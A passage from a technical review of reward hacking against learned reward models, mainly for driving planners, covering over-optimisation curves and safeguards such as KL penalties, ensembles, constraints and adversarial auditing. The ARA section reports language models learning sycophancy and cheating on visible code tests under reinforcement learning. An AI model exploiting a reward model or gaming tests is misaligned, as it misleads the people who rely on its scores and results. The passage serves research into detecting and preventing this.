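The best-known experiments on reward hacking in traffic used hand-written proxies. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine proxies in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately.

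In one traffic task, the policy controls the acceleration of automated cars that join a motorway from a ramp. The other cars follow a model of human driving. The true objective is to keep commutes short and acceleration low, but the proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp.

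Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and another is about to join. If it merges and all 21 cars slow to 23 metres per second, the average speed is 23. If it stops and the others continue at 25, the average across all 21 is 23.8. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the stopped car's passenger never arrives.

Five of the nine proxies led to policies with a low true reward. For four of those five, including three of the four traffic proxies, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. A developer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. In a traffic task, letting the policy choose its acceleration more precisely also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

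Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward across drives, but policies still exploited the difference. This matters for learned reward models because developers often judge them by their average agreement with the labels. A model can agree closely with the labels on ordinary driving and still be seriously wrong about the particular driving that optimisation produces.

The researchers put the gaps in these proxies on purpose, so the experiments can't show how often learned reward models have gaps. Pan and colleagues cite earlier cases with learned rewards. In several Atari games, training against a fixed reward predictor eventually produced high predicted scores and low actual ones. In Pong, a policy learned to keep hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

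Later work has mostly added examples rather than measurements. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, many of them involving exploited rewards. They argue that large pretrained models have not solved the problem and can make it worse. These accounts show that exploitation still happens, but not how often. In driving, extended comfort fell more during reinforcement learning for the larger version of ReCogDrive than for the smaller one. This fits the pattern Pan and colleagues reported, but with only two sizes to compare, the difference could have other causes.

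### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy optimises a learned reward model harder. They worked with language models, where the true objective is human approval. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models.

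At first, both the proxy and the gold reward rose. Then the gold reward peaked and fell while the proxy kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point:

Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

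Here R is the gain in gold reward. The coefficient α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's mistakes reduce the gain later. For best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β).

The divergence for best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward would peak at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples. The whole gain would be lost at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. A car that chooses among a few dozen trajectories may therefore stop well before such a peak, although a worse reward model would bring the peak closer. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. In these experiments, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

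Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to a higher gold reward. But the gold reward was itself a neural network, so the curves show how well one model can stand in for another rather than for human judgment.

Their result for policy size differs from that of Pan and colleagues. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the difference between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both, and the gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence. The results may differ because the larger networks in the traffic experiments found a manoeuvre that the smaller ones hadn't learned, while both language policies could already produce the kinds of answer that the reward model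 overrated. Developers of driving planners can't assume that either result will apply to their systems.

Training a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods of this kind, such as DPO. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted them when the gold reward was replaced with the share of comparisons that the policy won, as judged by GPT-4. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. A driving planner trained on preferences could learn that people tend to choose the slower trajectory and then slow down unnecessarily, but these experiments don't test that.

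### Evidence from driving

There is little direct evidence that planners exploit learned driving reward models. To show this, researchers would have to record a planner's predicted and true scores throughout optimisation. This is fairly easy in simulation, where a program can compute the true score, but most studies report only the finished planner's results.

The closest measured case is a search that runs while the car drives. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, present TOAD, which leaves both the planner and the reward model unchanged. It works as follows:

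1. It converts the planner's chosen trajectory into a sequence of accelerations and turning rates.
2. It samples 64 variations, converts them back into trajectories and scores them with the reward model. Penalties for discomfort and for moving far from the original choice reduce the scores.
3. It keeps the best eight and samples the next 64 around them.
4. After 5 or 100 repetitions, depending on the planner, it compares the resulting average trajectory with the original one and returns whichever has the higher score after the comfort penalty.

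Whether the search helped depended on the reward model. Models trained on a fixed set of trajectories were accurate on that set and did well when they only had to rank it, but they were much less accurate on other trajectories. Searching with them led to worse driving than the planner's original choice. Because TOAD returns a new trajectory only if it scores higher, this is a fairly clear case of optimisation raising a learned score while the true score falls. The result comes from search, so it doesn't show what would happen if a planner were trained on the same reward models.

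A reward model from another planner, DrivoR, remained accurate enough on new trajectories for the search to work. With this model, the search raised iPad's EPDMS on navhard from 34.7 to 49.8 and DrivoR's own from 54.6 to 56.3. Some of the gains still came with lower safety scores. On navtest, TOAD raised ZTRS's PDMS from 86.9 to 89.0 by increasing progress from 74.7 to 82.1, while the collision score fell from 98.8 to 98.4 and the drivable-area score from 99.5 to 98.6. The search improved the benchmark's own score, so it was not exploiting a mistaken prediction, but someone who cares more about safety might prefer the original planner.

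Other driving results resemble over-optimisation without proving it. ZTRS did better on navhard with its smaller set of trajectories, perhaps because its scores are less reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where extra candidates would add more overrated trajectories than good ones. EvaDrive's lower PDMS after four rounds could partly come from a reward model that overrates the later proposals. The reward model's predicted scores for each round would help to test this. DriveReward also preferred faster trajectories that crashed slightly more often, as one would expect if it missed some collisions.

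Researchers have also identified ways to exploit weaknesses in a scoring rule, rather than a learned model's mistakes, before anyone has measured a planner doing so. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out two in Waymo's rater feedback score. The score checks positions at only two times, so a planner could match the rated positions then and drift in between. It also counts only the best match, so a planner could learn to copy whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest. The paper's training reward therefore checks every second and combines the ratings with fixed weights.

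Behaviour changes much more clearly in simulated drivers that developers can steer. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents CNeVA, a model that generates traffic for testing automated cars. It learns from recorded driving, and the user can ask for higher scores on safety, staying on the road, speed or acceleration. Despite its name, the speed score is higher for slower driving, because it subtracts points for moving and turning fast.

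The table shows what happened when Lu and colleagues steered three versions towards a higher speed score. The first two learn safety and map scores only from road users within fixed limits of a hazard, and the final version replaces these limits with a gradual decline.

| Version | Gain in speed score | Road users counted as stalled | Average speed relative to recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 40,000 training steps | 51.3 | 75.9% | 61% |
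| Later, 200,000 training steps | 9.5 | 65.4% | 94% |
| Final, 200,000 training steps | 8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% |

The early version had by far the largest gain, but it achieved this by suppressing movement, which Lu and colleagues call reward hacking. The figure of 76 per cent is less striking than it sounds, because a road user counts as stalled if it moves less than 0.1 metres in a tenth of a second, and about 63 per cent of the final version's road users did so even without steering. The drop in average speed to 61 per cent of the recorded value is better evidence that the early version behaved differently.

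A program computes the speed score directly from the motion, and stopping maximises it. The score is therefore a poor measure of useful driving, and the result doesn't show a planner exploiting a learned model's error. It also doesn't show that the gradual limits in the final version solved the stalling. The later version with fixed limits had almost the same average speed as the final one, so the improvement probably came from longer training or other changes that Lu and colleagues made between the first two versions.

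## Safeguards during training

Developers can limit exploitation of the reward model by restricting how far training shifts the planner from its original behavior, by using the scores more cautiously, or by correcting the reward model during training. Much of the evidence for these safeguards comes from language and image models, and the driving experiments often test something slightly different.

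### Staying near the reference policy

A reward model is usually most reliable on trajectories like those in its training data. After imitation learning, the planner mostly proposes such trajectories, so a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy keeps training where the scores are more trustworthy. In a single scene, the planner then maximises

Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

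where q(a) is the reference policy's probability for trajectory a, p(a) is the new probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The new probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term μ(Σ p(a) − 1) and sets the derivative for each p(a) to zero:

r(a) − β(log(p(a) / q(a)) + 1) + μ = 0

Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = q(a) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the same for every trajectory and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy under the penalty is therefore the reference policy with each trajectory weighted by e^(reward/β).

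Suppose a trajectory that runs into a low trailer has a reference probability of 0.001, and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher than every other trajectory. With β = 0.1, its weight grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises to 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.999), or 13 per cent. With β = 0.5, the factor is only 2.7 and the probability rises to 0.3 per cent.

The penalty restrains good discoveries as much as it restrains exploits. If the high score is correct and the trajectory uses a safe gap that human drivers seldom took, β = 0.5 still leaves it at 0.3 per cent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the general point that a strong penalty makes the result depend on the quality of the reference policy, while a weak one allows exploitation again.

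Some methods replace the reference policy during training with a more recent version of the planner. Each replacement multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(r/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that k rounds at strength β therefore have the same optimum as one round at β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would raise the trailer path's probability back to 13 per cent. In that paper's language-model experiments, however, replacing the reference led to a higher true reward than a single round did, so the optimum doesn't fully predict the result of training.

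*MindDrive* (2025) provides evidence from driving that a KL penalty helps. Its planner uses a language model to choose manoeuvres and learns in CARLA, with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for events such as a collision or a missed stop sign. On Bench2Drive, imitation alone gave a driving score of 75.85 and a success rate of 49.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning without the penalty lowered these to 74.73 and 46.7 per cent, while the same training with the penalty raised them to 78.04 and 55.1 per cent. But training for more than two epochs reduced them to 73.69 and 45.1 per cent.

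*MindDrive* attributes these losses to forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier skills. Its reward comes from simulator events, not a learned model, so the results show that the penalty can preserve skills, but not that it prevents exploitation. IRL-VLA, which does use a learned reward, lost 1.4 points on collisions during reinforcement learning despite a KL penalty and an imitation loss.

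*MindDrive* also measures the divergence in the opposite direction, as Σ q(a) log(q(a) / p(a)). Raising the trailer path's probability from 0.1 to 13 per cent gives a penalty of 0.51 in the usual direction, before multiplying by β, but only 0.13 in this one. The reversed version mainly discourages the planner from dropping manoeuvres it already produces, and is a weaker defence against a rare trajectory with an inflated score.

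Even the usual penalty can fail if the reward model makes extreme errors. Suppose the model overrates a one-in-a-million trajectory by 10,000 points. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average reward, at a divergence of only 0.006. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a policy can gain unlimited reward this way with almost no divergence and no real improvement. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 rules this out, but scores learned from comparisons have no built-in upper limit. The language reward models tested in the paper appeared to have lighter tails, but the same can't be assumed of driving models without measuring them.

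A penalty on actions also misses changes that build up as the car drives, such as the gradual gain in speed in the closed-loop experiment by Zhu and colleagues. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalises differences in the states that the two policies visit, such as the speeds and positions the car reaches. In benchmark environments from Pan and colleagues, this led to a higher true reward than penalising differences in actions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the recommended strength as

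λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. At r = 0.9 the strength is 0.44σ, and at r = 0.5 it is 0.87σ. To use the formula, developers have to estimate a correlation with an objective that nobody has written down in full.

### Distrusting uncertain scores

A developer can train several reward models from different starting parameters, or on different samples of the data, and treat their disagreement as a warning. Such a group is called an ensemble. Instead of the average score, the planner can then maximise a lower confidence bound:

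r_low(s, a) = m(s, a) − k · σ(s, a)

where m is the average of the models' predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and k sets the degree of caution.

Suppose five models score turning left ahead of the oncoming car at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.40, and score waiting between 0.61 and 0.65. Turning has the higher average, at 0.72 compared with 0.63 for waiting. With k = 1, the lower bound is 0.50 for turning and 0.62 for waiting, so waiting scores higher.

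This kind of caution helps most against the unusual trajectories that selection tends to overrate. In the earlier example with 60 ordinary candidates and four worse but unusual ones, an unusual one got the highest score about two times in three. If the developers knew the standard deviation of each score's error and subtracted it from that score, this would happen about one time in five. Subtracting twice as much would reduce it to about one time in 40. But the subtraction also lowers the scores of good unusual trajectories, such as a swerve onto an empty hard shoulder to avoid a crash.

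The method fails when the models share an error. If all five learned from the same ten low-trailer crashes, they may all give the trailer path 0.92, and the lower bound is then also 0.92. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single model's error has a standard deviation of 0.14, and averaging five models reduces it only to 0.11. Adding more models can't bring it below 0.1. The shared part also doesn't show up in the disagreement between the models.

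Developers can check for this on labelled pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026), which studies reward models for language, treats a ranking as confident when the two options' uncertainty intervals don't overlap, and counts right and wrong confident rankings separately. For a driving model, the confidently wrong rankings matter most, because the lower bound doesn't protect against them.

Uncertainty can also determine where to apply the KL penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a method for image generators, applies a strong penalty mainly to samples with a high but uncertain reward. Generators trained this way learned as fast as those trained without a penalty and exploited the reward less.

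The closest driving results concern uncertainty in perception or planning, not in the reward. *SUPER-AD* (2025) estimates how uncertain it is that each place around the car is drivable and scores a trajectory by its least safe point, which reduced off-road failures. The planner in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates 128 trajectories and uses the spread of their speeds, which raised its driving score on one CARLA benchmark by 1.7 per cent. Both systems can respond to a scene that is hard to interpret, but neither paper tests whether an ensemble of reward models would keep a planner from exploiting the models' scores.

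### Limits instead of weights

Weights and gates allow enough progress to compensate for extra risk. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a limit on the expected safety cost:

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d

Here r contains objectives such as progress and comfort, c is the safety cost (for example, 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise), and d is the permitted average. The standard method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a multiplier. The planner maximises E[r] − λ(E[c] − d), and after each batch the algorithm updates the multiplier:

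λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where C is the average cost in the batch and η is a step size. Suppose d is 0.001, the planner crashes in 0.4 per cent of scenes and η is 100. The multiplier then rises by 0.3 per batch and keeps rising until the crash rate reaches the limit. At any one moment the planner still maximises a weighted sum, but the developer chooses an acceptable crash rate and training finds the weight. A priority order, like the one Abouelazm and colleagues tested, also avoids fixed weights, but it doesn't set a crash rate.

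Constraints can also give each type of event its own limit and multiplier, whereas *MindDrive* subtracts one point each for a collision, a red-light violation and a missed stop sign. Yang and colleagues mention separate constraints for safety, progress and comfort as future work. They also note that most reinforcement learning for pretrained driving policies currently follows GRPO.

A realistic limit would be very hard to enforce this way. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in a four-second scene. The estimate of one crash per 2,000 km for drunk teenage drivers, used earlier as a low standard, corresponds to one crash in 36,000 scenes. If that were the limit, most batches of 2,000 scenes would contain no crash and the multiplier would fall. A single crash would put the batch's average at 18 times the limit, and the multiplier would jump.

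A limit on average cost can also allow a planner to fail consistently in rare scenes. If low trailers appear in 0.1 per cent of scenes, a planner that hits every one of them and never crashes otherwise meets a limit of 0.001 crashes per scene. A stricter option limits conditional value at risk, here the average cost over the worst 1 per cent of scenes. The trailer crashes would make up a tenth of those scenes, giving an average of 0.1. But this requires enough trailer scenes in the training data, and no limit on an average guarantees that a particular drive will be safe. A run-time safety check is meant to provide that guarantee.

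If a learned model predicts the cost, the planner can exploit that model too. Suppose the model detects collisions with cars but misses those with trailers. As λ rises, car collisions are penalised more heavily, while trailer collisions still go unpenalised. The planner can meet the limit by giving up risky manoeuvres near cars and keeping those near trailers, so the predicted cost falls much further than the true one.

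### Refreshing the reward model

A KL penalty keeps the planner close to the data the reward model knows. Developers can also extend the data to cover the planner's new behaviour. They collect trajectories from the current planner, label them with a simulator or human raters, and train the reward model again on old and new data:

loss = (1 − α) · L_old + α · L_new

where L_old and L_new are the average losses on the two sets and α is the share given to new data. Then they resume training the planner and repeat the process.

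The missing examples become easier to find once the planner exploits the reward model's errors. In the earlier example, a set of 100,000 trajectories contained only ten crashes into low trailers. If 1 per cent of new scenes contain a trailer and the planner has learned to drive into all of them, 10,000 new trajectories will include about 100 such crashes. TOAD also found that reward models trained on a fixed set of trajectories were much less accurate on other trajectories, which supports using the planner's own proposals.

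Random samples from the planner still contain mostly ordinary driving, so developers search specifically for failures. Yang and colleagues describe several systems that do this when training planners. SpanVLA adds examples of unsafe driving and recovery, so that the planner learns what to avoid and how to correct a mistake. Counterfactual-VLA runs the planner, selects scenes it can learn from, and labels them with reasoning about alternative actions. The same data could train a reward model, with the planner's original trajectory as the bad example and the corrected one as the good example.

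Human takeovers provide examples of failures on real roads, but their labels are less certain. If a safety driver brakes for a trailer, nobody observes whether the car would have stopped by itself. Some drivers also intervene earlier than others, and a fault that doesn't look dangerous to the driver gets no label. A simulator can continue the drive without the intervention, but the result depends on how it models the other road users.

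According to Yang and colleagues, most developers still use takeovers and recoveries as a fixed dataset for one round of training. They call for a loop in which developers use failures as training signals, then test the new planner on the same kinds of hard cases. However, such a loop can't correct a bad labelling rule.

Adversarial retraining doesn't wait for the planner to find the model's mistakes. A search or a second policy looks for trajectories that the model overrates, and these go into the next round of training. In a simulator, it can look directly for the largest difference between predicted and true score:

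a* = argmax [r_model(s, a) − r_sim(s, a)]

Searching for the reward model's errors adds the most misleading examples to its training data, which ordinary sampling would rarely produce. But once the model learns to penalise the trailer crashes, the search may find crashes with parked motorcycles instead. If the next round contains only motorcycles, the model may forget the trailers. Training on too many extreme cases can also make its scores for ordinary driving worse. Keeping old examples in every batch reduces both problems. EvaDrive's adversarial loop penalises the planner's good trajectories as well as its bad ones.

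### Correcting a proxy with measured events

Refreshing the model improves its scores between rounds of training. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, correct the training signal directly with events that occur when the car drives. They split the true advantage of a trajectory into two parts:

A_true(s, a) = Φ(s, a) + Δ(s, a)

Φ is a proxy that is easy to compute for every candidate, and Δ is the *residual*, the difference between the true advantage and the proxy. Since the policy gradient is an average of advantages multiplied by ∇ log π, it splits into a proxy part and a residual part for any proxy. Estimating the residual from real drives is less noisy than estimating the whole advantage if the proxy is good enough. When the proxy and the true advantage have equal variance, this means their correlation must exceed 0.5.

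The proxy in CRAFT is a simplified simulation with a hand-written score. At each state the car reaches, it simulates all the planner's candidates for two seconds, while nearby vehicles continue briefly and then brake. It scores each candidate on progress, route following, collisions and rule violations, then compares it with the rest of the group, as GRPO does. It never divides by a standard deviation below 5 points, so tiny differences in score don't produce full-sized updates.

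This proxy needs correcting because, like most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues tested, it can rank a crash above waiting. With the published settings, a candidate can earn up to 8 points for progress at each tenth of a second and loses 60 points for a fast first collision. If it makes maximum progress and crashes after one second, it earns about 73 points and loses about 49, both after discounting, while a stationary car earns 0.

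The correction comes from the one trajectory the car follows in CARLA. The program subtracts 5 points for a collision, 2 for running a red light or a stop sign, and 0.5 for leaving the road or the route. It passes part of each penalty back to earlier decisions and divides the total by 8, so a collision gives an advantage of −0.625 at the step where it happens and −0.5 one step earlier. Because all these terms are negative, the correction can lower the value of a trajectory that the proxy scored too high, but it can't directly raise the value of a safe one that the proxy scored too low.

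CRAFT also keeps the planner near a "teacher", a running average of the planner's earlier versions that starts from the pretrained policy. After each update, the teacher's parameters are set to 99 per cent of their old values plus 1 per cent of the planner's. The pretrained policy's share of the teacher falls to half after 69 updates, so the teacher holds the planner less closely to that policy over time.

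Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three planners on Bench2Drive. Each cell shows the driving score and then the success rate in per cent.

| Planner | Before fine-tuning | Proxy only | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 73.46 / 53.64 | 75.27 / 55.91 | 75.79 / 56.36 |
| MindDrive | 62.60 / 40.45 | 65.12 / 43.18 | 67.45 / 46.36 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 66.43 / 45.45 | 68.40 / 48.18 | 71.10 / 50.45 |

The correction added 2.7 points to SparseDriveV2's driving score, more than the 1.9 points from adding the proxy. For HiP-AD it added only 0.5 points and one more successful route out of 220. That difference could be due to chance, because the results come from single runs, and repeated evaluations of five other planners had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points. Emergency braking improved for all three planners, but the success rate for merging fell from 46.3 to 40.0 per cent for HiP-AD and from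 43.8 to 40.0 per cent for SparseDriveV2.

With more training data, the planner trained only on the proxy eventually got worse, while CRAFT kept improving. One would expect this if the planner were exploiting the proxy's errors, although Chen and colleagues don't measure those errors directly. The gains also shrank in other settings. Training on Bench2Drive raised the driving score on another benchmark, Longest6 v2, by 2.2 points but didn't change the success rate.

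A learned reward model could replace the hand-written proxy, since the split works for any Φ. DriveReward anchors a learned signal more simply, by mixing learned and rule-based scores. Moving from CARLA to the road is harder. The correction depends on collisions and violations, which harm no one in a simulator. On the road, it would have to learn from near misses and takeovers, whose labels are less certain.

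### Searching for exploits on purpose

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one network to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploits. They tested the method, ARA, on language models. The first network, the Hacker, writes answers and maximises

R + λ log A

with a KL penalty that keeps its text plausible. R is the reward model's score, and A is the probability, according to the second network, that the answer is genuinely good. This second network, the Auditor, receives the reward model's internal features instead of the answer or its score.

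The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may simply be good. For each question, the training data contain a preferred and a rejected answer, and the difference between their features gives a direction of improvement. The program selects likely exploits with

S = (1 − C) · G

where G measures how far the Hacker's score exceeds that of the preferred answer, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures how closely the Hacker's answer follows the direction of improvement, with 1 for a perfect match. If the preferred answer scores 0.8, the rejected one 0.4 and the Hacker's 1.0, G is 0.5. With C = 0.2, S is 0.4.

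To keep the two networks balanced, the Auditor eventually learns only while the Hacker is fooling it. A store of old, undetected exploits prevents forgetting, and the Hacker trains against a slowly changing copy of the Auditor. When this stage ends, the Auditor stays fixed and reduces the reward in ordinary training:

R_gated = R · A^γ

Among answers that the reward model scored above 0.85, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With γ = 2, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.71 at a probability of 0.89 and to 0.04 at a probability of 0.21.

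The table shows results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means cheating on visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
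| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adversarial retraining (Adv-RM) | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retraining on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| ARA | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The KL penalty and the ensemble both reduced exploitation, but much of it remained and helpfulness fell. Adv-RM finds examples through disagreement between reward models, so it misses errors they share. Retraining on the Hacker's answers worked better, and using the Auditor worked better still. Beigi and colleagues say the Auditor outperformed retraining because a policy can learn to exploit a reward model that developers repair only once. But their Auditor is also fixed during the final training, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit it too.

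Parts of the method would be easier to apply in driving. A simulator can compute whether a highly rated trajectory crashes, so developers wouldn't have to infer exploits from directions in feature space. The search that Xu and colleagues use in TOAD could replace the Hacker. Because it varies accelerations and turning rates, it could keep the exploits physically possible, as the KL penalty keeps the Hacker's text plausible.

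But whether a trajectory exploits the reward model depends on the scene. The path into the trailer is harmless on an empty road, so a search over trajectories alone would miss it unless the dataset included a scene with the trailer. Developers would have to search for scenes as well, and a generated scene is useful only if the reward model would make the same mistake on real images.

False alarms would also matter more. The Auditor misclassified between 4 and 9 per cent of cases in tests with many exploits. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 0.4 per cent of a planner's trajectories are unsafe ones that the reward model misses. An Auditor that detected 93 per cent of these and flagged 6 per cent of the others would flag about 16 harmless trajectories for every unsafe one it caught. If the harmless ones included rare emergency manoeuvres, the planner would learn to avoid those as well.

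ARA also relies on the reward model's features containing a sign of the exploit, even if the final score ignores that sign. The features did contain one in the language tasks, but if a driving model's features contain no trace of a dark car at dusk, the Auditor can't detect the collision either.

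## Tests before use and checks on the road

Safeguards during training do not remove all of the reward model's errors. Developers therefore have to measure the remaining errors before relying on the scores, and the car needs protection that still works when the scores are wrong.

### Errors on unsafe trajectories

DriveReward's collision score matched the label about 81 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many crashes the model missed. Suppose 10 of 100 test trajectories collide. A model that makes 19 errors could detect all ten collisions and wrongly fail 19 safe trajectories, or miss all ten and wrongly fail nine safe ones. Two rates distinguish these cases. The *miss rate* is the share of unsafe trajectories that the model passes, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of safe ones that it fails.

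Developers need many unsafe examples to estimate a model's miss rate reliably. If a model misses none of 300 independent unsafe trajectories, they can be 95 per cent confident only that its miss rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 examples without a miss. Each type of hazard needs its own set of examples, because 3,000 crashes into cars provide little evidence about the miss rate for crashes into trailers.

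Both rates depend on the score at which a trajectory passes, so researchers often report measures that cover every threshold. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) tests several methods for scoring danger and reports two such measures, AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collision gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe trajectory. AUPRC summarises how many of the flagged trajectories are unsafe as the threshold changes. AUPRC is more informative when crashes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 trajectories collide, a model that flags 90 of them and only 5 per cent of the safe ones will raise 495 false alarms, so 85 per cent of its warnings will be wrong.

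The source of the test labels matters as much as the measure. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* bases its main results on 1,656 test cases from the DeepAccident dataset, which has its own collision labels. Bench2Drive has none, so the researchers computed labels for it with a geometric overlap test. They mark those results as circular for any method derived from the same test. A reward model trained on NAVSIM's subscores has the same problem when developers test it on those subscores.

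With pass-or-fail labels, some errors are also much worse than others. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) points out that two trajectories a few centimetres apart can have opposite labels, although a scoring network receives almost identical inputs for both. The paper adds synthetic training trajectories near this boundary and reports better driving. A test could similarly shift a safe trajectory sideways in small steps into a parked car. A model that changes its answer 5 centimetres late has made a small error, but one that still passes a trajectory half a metre into the car has failed to detect the car.

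A test can also omit the objective that matters. Chen and colleagues' benchmark for DriveReward leaves out two of the model's seven scores. They dropped comfort because nearly every trajectory passes, and time to collision because they consider the collision score an adequate substitute. But a left turn just ahead of the oncoming car passes the collision check and fails the time-to-collision check, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can recognise a near miss.

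### Calibration and agreement with people

A collision head is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often collisions occur. Among 10,000 trajectories that it gives a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a collision, about 500 should collide. If 800 do, the head is overconfident, and any rule that weighs risk against progress will accept too much risk.

A head can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in particular conditions. If 90 per cent of those trajectories are in daylight and 3.3 per cent of them collide, while the rest are at dusk and 20 per cent of them collide, the overall rate is still 5 per cent. Developers therefore need separate checks for lighting, weather, speed and type of road user. They also need to check the trajectories that the planner selects. Selection favours overrated trajectories, so a head that is calibrated on all 64 candidates can be badly overconfident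 about the selected one.

For qualities without a rule, people have to supply the reference. Raw agreement can mislead here too, and researchers often correct it for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the model and the judge chose independently, each with their usual preferences. Always choosing the human driver's trajectory, which would match 78 per cent of the labels in the DriveCritic test, has a κ of 0, because the agreement expected by chance is also 78 per cent. Developers also need several judges for each pair, because a model can't be expected to agree with one expert more often than a second expert does.

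### Distance between reward functions

All these tests compare individual scores, but a planner responds only to differences between trajectories in the same scene. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores changes to a reward that can't affect the best policy. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward R into a standard form:

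C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s′ is the situation after action a, γ is the discount factor, and the average E runs over randomly drawn situations S and S′ and actions A. The distance between two rewards is then

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between their standard forms. D is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

γ is 0 for a planner that treats a whole trajectory as one action and receives one reward for it. The first formula then only subtracts the average score for the scene. The invented scores below show why this matters.

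| Scene | Trajectory | True score | Predicted score | True, minus scene average | Predicted, minus scene average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | A | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Empty road | B | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Busy junction | C | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Busy junction | D | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The true and predicted scores have a correlation of 0.96 because the reward model correctly scores the junction lower than the empty road. But in both scenes, it gives the worse trajectory the higher score. Subtracting each scene's average score gives a correlation of −1 and an EPIC distance of 1, the largest possible. A developer who checked only the first correlation would miss the wrong rankings within scenes.

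A small distance also limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that the best policy for a learned reward loses at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

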